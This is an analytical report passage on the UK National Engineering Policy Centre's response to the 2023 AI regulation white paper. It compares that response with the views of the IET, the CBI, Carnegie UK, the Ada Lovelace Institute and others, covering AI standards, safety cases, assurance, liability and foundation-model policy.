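ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should set up, maintain and keep improving its management of AI. The NEPC expected it to bring a "step-change" in what companies demand of their suppliers. ISO/IEC (2023) published it that December. BSI's *Artificial intelligence management system* (2026) describes the version that the UK and Europe have since adopted, which has the same requirements and under which companies can be certified. A certificate is evidence that a company has good procedures, but not that a particular car or scanner is safe.

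ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risks specific to AI, which any organisation can adapt. The NEPC wrote that it was "due to be published shortly", but ISO/IEC (2023) had published it on 6 February, before the white paper appeared and about four months before the NEPC responded. The white paper also listed it as under development. The NEPC may have relied on the white paper or on its own workshop of April 2022. The mistake is minor, but the NEPC's complaint that regulators do not always know which standards exist applied here to the NEPC itself and to the government department in charge of AI.

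| Standard | Subject | Status in June 2023 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Transparency | Published March 2022 | In force |
| IEEE 7009 | Fail-safe design | Draft | Published July 2024 |
| IEEE P2817 | Verification | Draft | Draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management systems | Draft | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | Published February 2023 | In force |

A company following the NEPC's advice at the time could therefore have used only two of the five documents. IEEE had approved the fail-safe project in June 2017 and took seven years to publish the result.

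### Who writes the standards and who applies them

The white paper proposed that regulators encourage the use of standards in three layers. The first would cover general matters such as management and risk, the second particular problems such as bias or transparency, and the third a single sector. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI might use a general management standard and then one on bias, and the financial regulator could add its own guidance. The NEPC also wanted both general and sector-specific standards. It noted that engineers in the nuclear and space industries are used to fail-safe design, but that other sectors do not have the same experience.

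The NEPC recommended standards but also gave reasons to distrust them. It said that established companies tend to write them, because committees often consist of people who can afford to attend, and that some will try to manipulate any standard to their own advantage. It warned that relying too much on industry's own codes and standards could put users at risk, and said that somebody needed to define how far industry should be "setting the bar for public trust".

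These are serious objections, and the NEPC did little to answer them. It asked only for standards bodies to cooperate and for the UK to play an active part, when it could also have proposed paying for small companies, patients' groups or safety researchers to attend committees. It also wanted professional engineering institutions and public purchasers to promote the use of standards. If a hospital requires its suppliers to meet a standard that the largest suppliers wrote, it may exclude smaller competitors without making patients any safer. The safety case offers some protection, because a regulator can ask whether the evidence covers the actual hazards as well as whether the company has met the standard.

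The NEPC was firmer about international standards. Companies develop AI quickly and across borders, so it thought the UK could not realistically write its own standards, and that trying would cut the country off from the most advanced systems. It wanted the UK to help write international standards and then decide how to apply them at home. For example, regulators in two countries could accept the same method for testing an emergency stop but require different stopping distances. The government already largely agreed, since it had promised in the white paper to promote global standards and had left regulators to choose among them. Tailoring is useful only up to a point, because a company gains little from meeting an international standard if British regulators then ask for too much extra evidence.

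### Competence, safety and human control

Standards and safety cases depend on the people who write and use them. The NEPC suggested that the government work with universities, accrediting institutions and companies to explore accreditation for developing and using AI. Contributors to the roundtable worried that the quality of models would suffer because new software tools were making it easier to become a developer. The NEPC wanted accreditation to reflect the whole life of a system, since someone who can train a good model may know little about maintaining it in a hospital for five years. At the roundtable, Habli doubted that accreditation would guarantee competence. Even if it did, competent people can still build a dangerous product, so regulators would also need evidence about the product.

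The NEPC also asked the government to say more clearly what it meant by "safety". A fuller description could name hazards that occur in many sectors, or state how far regulators should reduce certain risks. It would have to specify whether it referred to the AI technology or the whole system. The glossary of the government's 2024 response defined "safety and security" as "the protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population". This definition is broad enough to include a road death, but it does not mention physical harm, which the NEPC had wanted it to do, or help regulators decide how much risk is acceptable.

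The NEPC had modest requirements for human control in mind. A doctor might be able to refuse to use an AI decision aid in a particular case, or to receive an explanation before accepting its recommendation. Both ideas suit systems that give advice, but they do not help a passenger in a driverless car, who has to rely on fail-safe design. Even a doctor's right to refuse is of little use without the time and information to disagree, and the NEPC acknowledged that ways of explaining AI decisions to clinicians were still being researched.

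### Assurance policy since the consultation

Question 21 asked which tools, other than regulation, would most help organisations apply the principles. Respondents strongly supported technical standards and assurance techniques, as the NEPC had. They suggested impact assessments, performance monitoring, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Some wanted outsiders to check AI models through bias audits or certification, and a small number wanted legal requirements for high-risk uses. The government's summary of these answers does not mention safety cases, the NEPC's most distinctive proposal.

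In reply, the government promised an introduction to AI assurance in 2024 and, by the end of that year, a scheme called AI Management Essentials, which would set a minimum standard of good practice for companies that sell AI. It had already published real examples of assurance in June 2023. It also said that the AI Standards Hub, which it supports, offers training and information on standards. Training helps people use standards, but it doesn't reduce the cost of sitting on a standards committee.

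The white paper expected a market to develop in which specialist firms check other companies' AI, because few organisations could do all the work themselves. Three years later, Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, was consulting on how the energy sector should test, evaluate and govern AI. Its *AI assurance in the energy sector*, open for responses until 12 August 2026, asked whether current approaches were sufficient or whether Ofgem should issue further guidance focused on outcomes. The NEPC had said that individual regulators would still have to do this kind of work.

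The proposed AI Growth Lab could also provide evidence of how a whole system behaves among real users, which the NEPC had said a model's accuracy could not show. Narayan told Parliament in June 2026 that the lab would allow companies to deploy AI products "under close supervision in live markets", according to Parallel Parliament. A short trial would be unlikely to reveal rare accidents, however.

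The Academy returned to assurance in November 2026, when it responded to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), a call for evidence that included questions about more autonomous systems. In its summary, the Academy argues for using AI where it improves a defined engineering or operational decision and brings measurable benefits, and against treating greater autonomy as a goal in itself. It also lists "assurance across the full operational lifecycle" among its priorities.

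This differs from the 2023 response mainly in emphasis. The NEPC had already recommended checks on systems while they are running, but wrote mostly about the evidence a regulator would need before approving a product. In an electricity network, initial approval is not enough. A model that forecasts demand accurately today may become unreliable as households buy electric cars and heat pumps, even if nobody alters it, so the operator has to keep testing it and keep its safety case up to date.

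## How other organisations answered

The government received 409 written responses to the white paper, or 359 after officials removed duplicates and blanks. Of six other organisations that published their views, all but the CBI went further than the National Engineering Policy Centre (NEPC), asking for new law or firmer use of existing law.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and the CBI, a business group with over 1,100 corporate members, each sent the government a response titled *AI regulation* (2023). Charlesworth, Fotheringham and colleagues summarised their submission from the University of Bristol Law School in *What are the main shortcomings of the ‘pro-innovation approach to AI regulation’*. Glenster (2023) wrote *Written evidence for the Office for Artificial Intelligence* for the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge. Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation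 that had developed the idea behind the Online Safety Bill, commented on the general approach instead of answering the questions one by one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, published its briefing *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) in July, after the consultation had closed.

| Organisation | Is a non-statutory start enough? | Who should coordinate? | Standards and assurance | Foundation models |
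|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEPC | Probably; a duty might change little | Central functions and voluntary cooperation | Essential, with public safety cases | No answer |
| IET | No; a duty is necessary | Oversight body with sanctions | Government-funded safety guidance | More openness about limits and training data |
| CBI | Yes; no duty | Hub without enforcement powers | Useful if voluntary | Left to techUK, a trade association |
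| Charlesworth and colleagues | No; regulators could not enforce the principles | Government's plan lacks vital detail | Not in their summary | No proposal in their summary |
| Glenster | No; the principles should bind companies | Central functions with power over regulators | Compulsory public risk assessments | No separate proposal |
| Carnegie UK | No; take precautions from the start | Existing regulators, with legal powers to share information | Testing by suppliers and an independent institute | No separate proposal |
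| Ada Lovelace Institute | No; a duty with public reporting | Central functions, perhaps with an ombudsman | Useful but immature | Legislation and compulsory reporting |

### Whether existing law was enough

The CBI opposed a duty to have due regard to the principles because regulators already have strong mandates in their own sectors. It feared that a fixed legal obligation would make regulators slower to adapt as AI changed. The IET thought regulators might not take the principles seriously without a duty. It would have allowed exemptions, and wanted to avoid duplicating work in areas where people had already shown they used AI carefully.

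Others thought the duty too weak. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that a regulator could satisfy it simply by telling the government that it had considered the principles. The institute wanted regulators to report their progress to Parliament against set targets. Glenster feared that people would see the duty as "little more than a tick-box exercise" and preferred to require companies to show how they had identified and dealt with the risks of their AI. Regulators could fine those that did not.

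The NEPC had also predicted that a duty might make little difference, but more hopefully, because it expected regulators to follow the principles anyway. Glenster worried that regulators with little discretion under their governing law might turn to the principles only after meeting their other priorities. It was hard to say in 2023 how many regulators were in that position because, as Charlesworth and colleagues pointed out, the white paper did not map regulators' existing responsibilities and powers.

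Carnegie UK thought the government had neglected an existing law. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure that it is safe, and to do any testing this requires. In 2018 the government confirmed in a parliamentary answer that the section applies to AI and machine learning software, so the supplier of a warehouse robot, for example, already had to test it.

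The NEPC asked for evidence of safety but did not mention this provision, which would have strengthened its case. Section 6 places the cost of testing on the supplier and gives the Health and Safety Executive a legal basis for demanding results. But it does not specify a particular test, and it does not help someone unfairly refused a loan by a bank's model.

Carnegie UK also called the government's "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed", arguing that harmful uses of AI would be entrenched before regulators had gathered enough evidence to act. It recommended a version of the precautionary principle that a group of government risk specialists had set out in 2002, after the controversies over BSE and genetically modified food. The principle applies when there is good reason to expect harm but too much scientific uncertainty to assess the risk with confidence. Companies may still go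 ahead, but regulators act on early signs of harm. A safety case is also hardest to write when the principle applies, because the developer has to estimate how likely each hazard is.

### A second engineering response

The NEPC describes itself as "a unified voice for 43 professional engineering organisations". Its response does not list them, and the IET's response does not mention the NEPC, so the two documents do not show whether the IET is a partner. If it is, the IET publicly took a firmer line than the partnership on the main legal question. Otherwise, the NEPC does not represent one of the largest engineering societies. Either way, an official who read only the NEPC's response would have missed a substantial engineering argument for legislation.

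The NEPC and the IET both supported disclosure of AI use but doubted the value of a general label, which the IET thought people would ignore as they ignore cookie notices on websites. The NEPC also wanted more training for regulators, while the IET wanted the government to fund short courses for the wider workforce. In an IET survey, half of the engineering employers that considered AI important to growth said they lacked the skills to take advantage of it.

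The IET was more critical of the white paper on safety than the NEPC was. The government had presented nuclear fusion as a successful large-scale use of AI and asked regulators to weigh the benefits lost when AI is not used. The IET objected that a safety-critical system must reach the accepted level of safety "regardless of opportunity costs". The NEPC emphasised physical harm but did not challenge the government on this point.

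### Coordination and money

The IET feared that regulators would issue contradictory guidance and that some industries would have no obvious regulator. It proposed an oversight body that could punish misuse, possibly within the Health and Safety Executive. The CBI also wanted better coordination, but through an "AI Governance Hub" that would advise businesses and help regulators share experts, with no enforcement powers. It opposed placing the hub inside an existing regulator because that regulator would then become the AI regulator in practice.

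The CBI preferred to put the hub in a proposed new agency in the Cabinet Office. This would give the hub influence across government, but Charlesworth and colleagues had already warned that the white paper gave ministers too much control and threatened regulators' independence. Putting the hub at the centre of government could make this worse.

Carnegie UK agreed with ministers that a new AI regulator would cause confusion, but doubted that existing regulators could cooperate as the government expected without legal powers to share information. The NEPC had noticed the same weakness but proposed only that the government encourage cooperation. Carnegie UK's remedy fits the problem better, because a regulator without the legal power to share information cannot do so, however willing it is.

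Other respondents were also more specific than the NEPC about funding. Carnegie UK noted that Ofcom, the communications regulator, then employed about 1,000 people and had permission to recruit 300 more to regulate social media. The government would pay at first, and fees from the largest companies would later cover the cost. Carnegie UK suggested a similar arrangement for AI suppliers. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed that regulation in fields such as civil aviation, nuclear power and medicines costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and expected AI regulation to need a similar amount. The government's £10 million package of February 2024 was far smaller.

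### What standards and assurance can do

All the organisations that discussed standards saw some use for them, but they disagreed about whether they should be compulsory. The CBI thought compulsory standards could freeze development while many standards were still unfinished. It also opposed a general requirement to tell people when AI is in use. The IET wanted the government to pay a trusted body, such as the British Standards Institution or the Health and Safety Executive, to write guidance on safe use. The guidance would not be legally binding but would give users a firm benchmark. Public funding could also reduce large companies' influence over standards, which the NEPC had criticised.

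The Ada Lovelace Institute feared that assurance could become "a point of failure" if policymakers expected too much of a young market. It noted that charities, academics and companies had carried out many of the best-known assessments of AI without developers' permission, often with little access to the systems. It therefore wanted the government to give outside assessors more resources and power, and suggested compulsory impact assessments in some sectors.

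Glenster proposed risk assessments similar to the NEPC's safety cases, but companies would have to publish them, the public and civil rights groups could challenge them, and regulators would have to review them. This would make it harder for a company to leave out an awkward hazard, but it would also give already stretched regulators a lot of extra work.

### Questions the engineers left out

The NEPC wanted disadvantaged communities to be able to challenge harmful effects of AI, but it did not answer the questions on redress or say where these communities should take a complaint. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a pilot AI ombudsman, who would help people resolve complaints and show regulators what harms were occurring. According to the UK government, over half of those who answered the consultation's question on redress thought existing routes were inadequate. People often cannot tell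 that AI has harmed them, and going to court is expensive. Officials promised further analysis but did not promise an ombudsman.

The NEPC also did not say who should be liable when a system causes harm. A hypothetical case in the UK government's 2024 response shows why liability is hard to assign. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign foundation model trained on biased data. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, who brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm would tend to be liable under equality law, although it is in a poor position to correct the model.

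The CBI wanted guidance on such cases, starting with generative AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought legislation might be necessary because powerful companies can use contracts to pass the risk to smaller ones. The IET wanted a new law. It argued that when a person operates a machine, a victim can often show that someone was negligent, but the person overseeing an AI system may have done nothing wrong. This would have been a natural subject for the NEPC, given its work on autonomous vehicles.

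Respondents as a whole were less united on liability than the government's main summary suggests. Officials wrote in the summary that most respondents disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively, but in the more detailed annex they wrote that most "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed".

The NEPC came closer to an answer on sandboxes. Asked about consumer confidence, it recommended "living labs", in which people try a new technology under controlled conditions so researchers can see whether users accept and benefit from it. However, these test the technology, not the rules. The CBI wanted a regulatory sandbox that would eventually cover many sectors and regulators. Respondents most often named healthcare and medical devices as the field that would benefit most, followed by financial services and transport. The NEPC had studied healthcare and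 transport in detail, so it could have given useful advice.

The NEPC's response was not the only one that contained little about foundation models. Neither Glenster nor Carnegie UK made separate proposals for them, although Carnegie UK wanted an international safety testing institute independent of AI companies. The Academy sent evidence on large language models to a House of Lords committee in September 2023, almost three months after the consultation had closed.

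### The government's position on general-purpose AI

By June 2023, before the consultation closed, the government had set up a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce and announced an international summit on AI safety. Sanchez-Graells (2023), one of the Bristol authors, observed that the biggest developments were happening outside the white paper's sector-by-sector model of regulation. Before the summit in November, seven leading AI companies published their safety policies at the government's request. The new AI Safety Institute then began testing advanced models, but it was not a regulator and relied on companies to grant access voluntarily.

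In February 2024 the UK government conceded that regulating AI by its use might miss significant risks from highly capable general-purpose systems. For example, if hospitals and recruiters use the same biased model, its bias can lead to discrimination in both. Officials proposed binding requirements for developers, which might cover risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data.

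The government still had to decide which systems to include. Half of those who answered the relevant question thought computing power was an inadequate measure. The IET explained that newer models are increasingly efficient, so any threshold would have to keep changing. Officials kept computing power as a possible measure but proposed to combine it with tests of what a model can do, and to revise the thresholds as AI advances.

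They also set demanding conditions for legislation. The government would have to conclude that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and be confident that new rules would significantly reduce risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited ministers with "evolving and strengthening" their approach. It had earlier made more concrete proposals, under which developers would have to give the government access to training data and the results of internal audits, and perhaps notify it when they began to train a large new model.

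### Evidence of influence

It is hard to tell from the published figures how much any one response counted. Officials calculated the share of respondents who held each view from 209 online responses and 66 emails that followed the consultation questions. They read another 84 emails only for their arguments. Carnegie UK's general comments would belong with those 84, while the NEPC's numbered answers were easy to count. The UK government does not mention weighting responses by membership, which suggests that a response on behalf of 450,000 engineers counted the same as one from a student.

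None of the six organisations compared here appears in the government's list of online respondents, so the NEPC's absence from that list does not show that officials ignored the NEPC. The list does include the University of York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. The NEPC had recommended the programme's guidance on safety cases, but officials could have learned about that guidance directly from York.

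The UK government recorded that some participants in its discussions with academics and research organisations wanted AI engineers and developers to be certified. Ten Holter had argued for this at the BCS roundtable on safety, which officials attended. The government may well have heard the idea there, before the NEPC repeated it in writing.

Officials reproduced the Ada Lovelace Institute's diagram of the foundation model supply chain to show which companies future rules would target. They evidently used the institute's work, although this does not prove that its recommendations changed their minds. There is no comparable evidence that they used the NEPC's work. The government did provide guidance and money for regulators' skills, as the NEPC had wanted, but many other respondents had asked for the same things. The government's largest change of position concerned the developers of general-purpose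 AI, a subject on which the NEPC had offered no advice.
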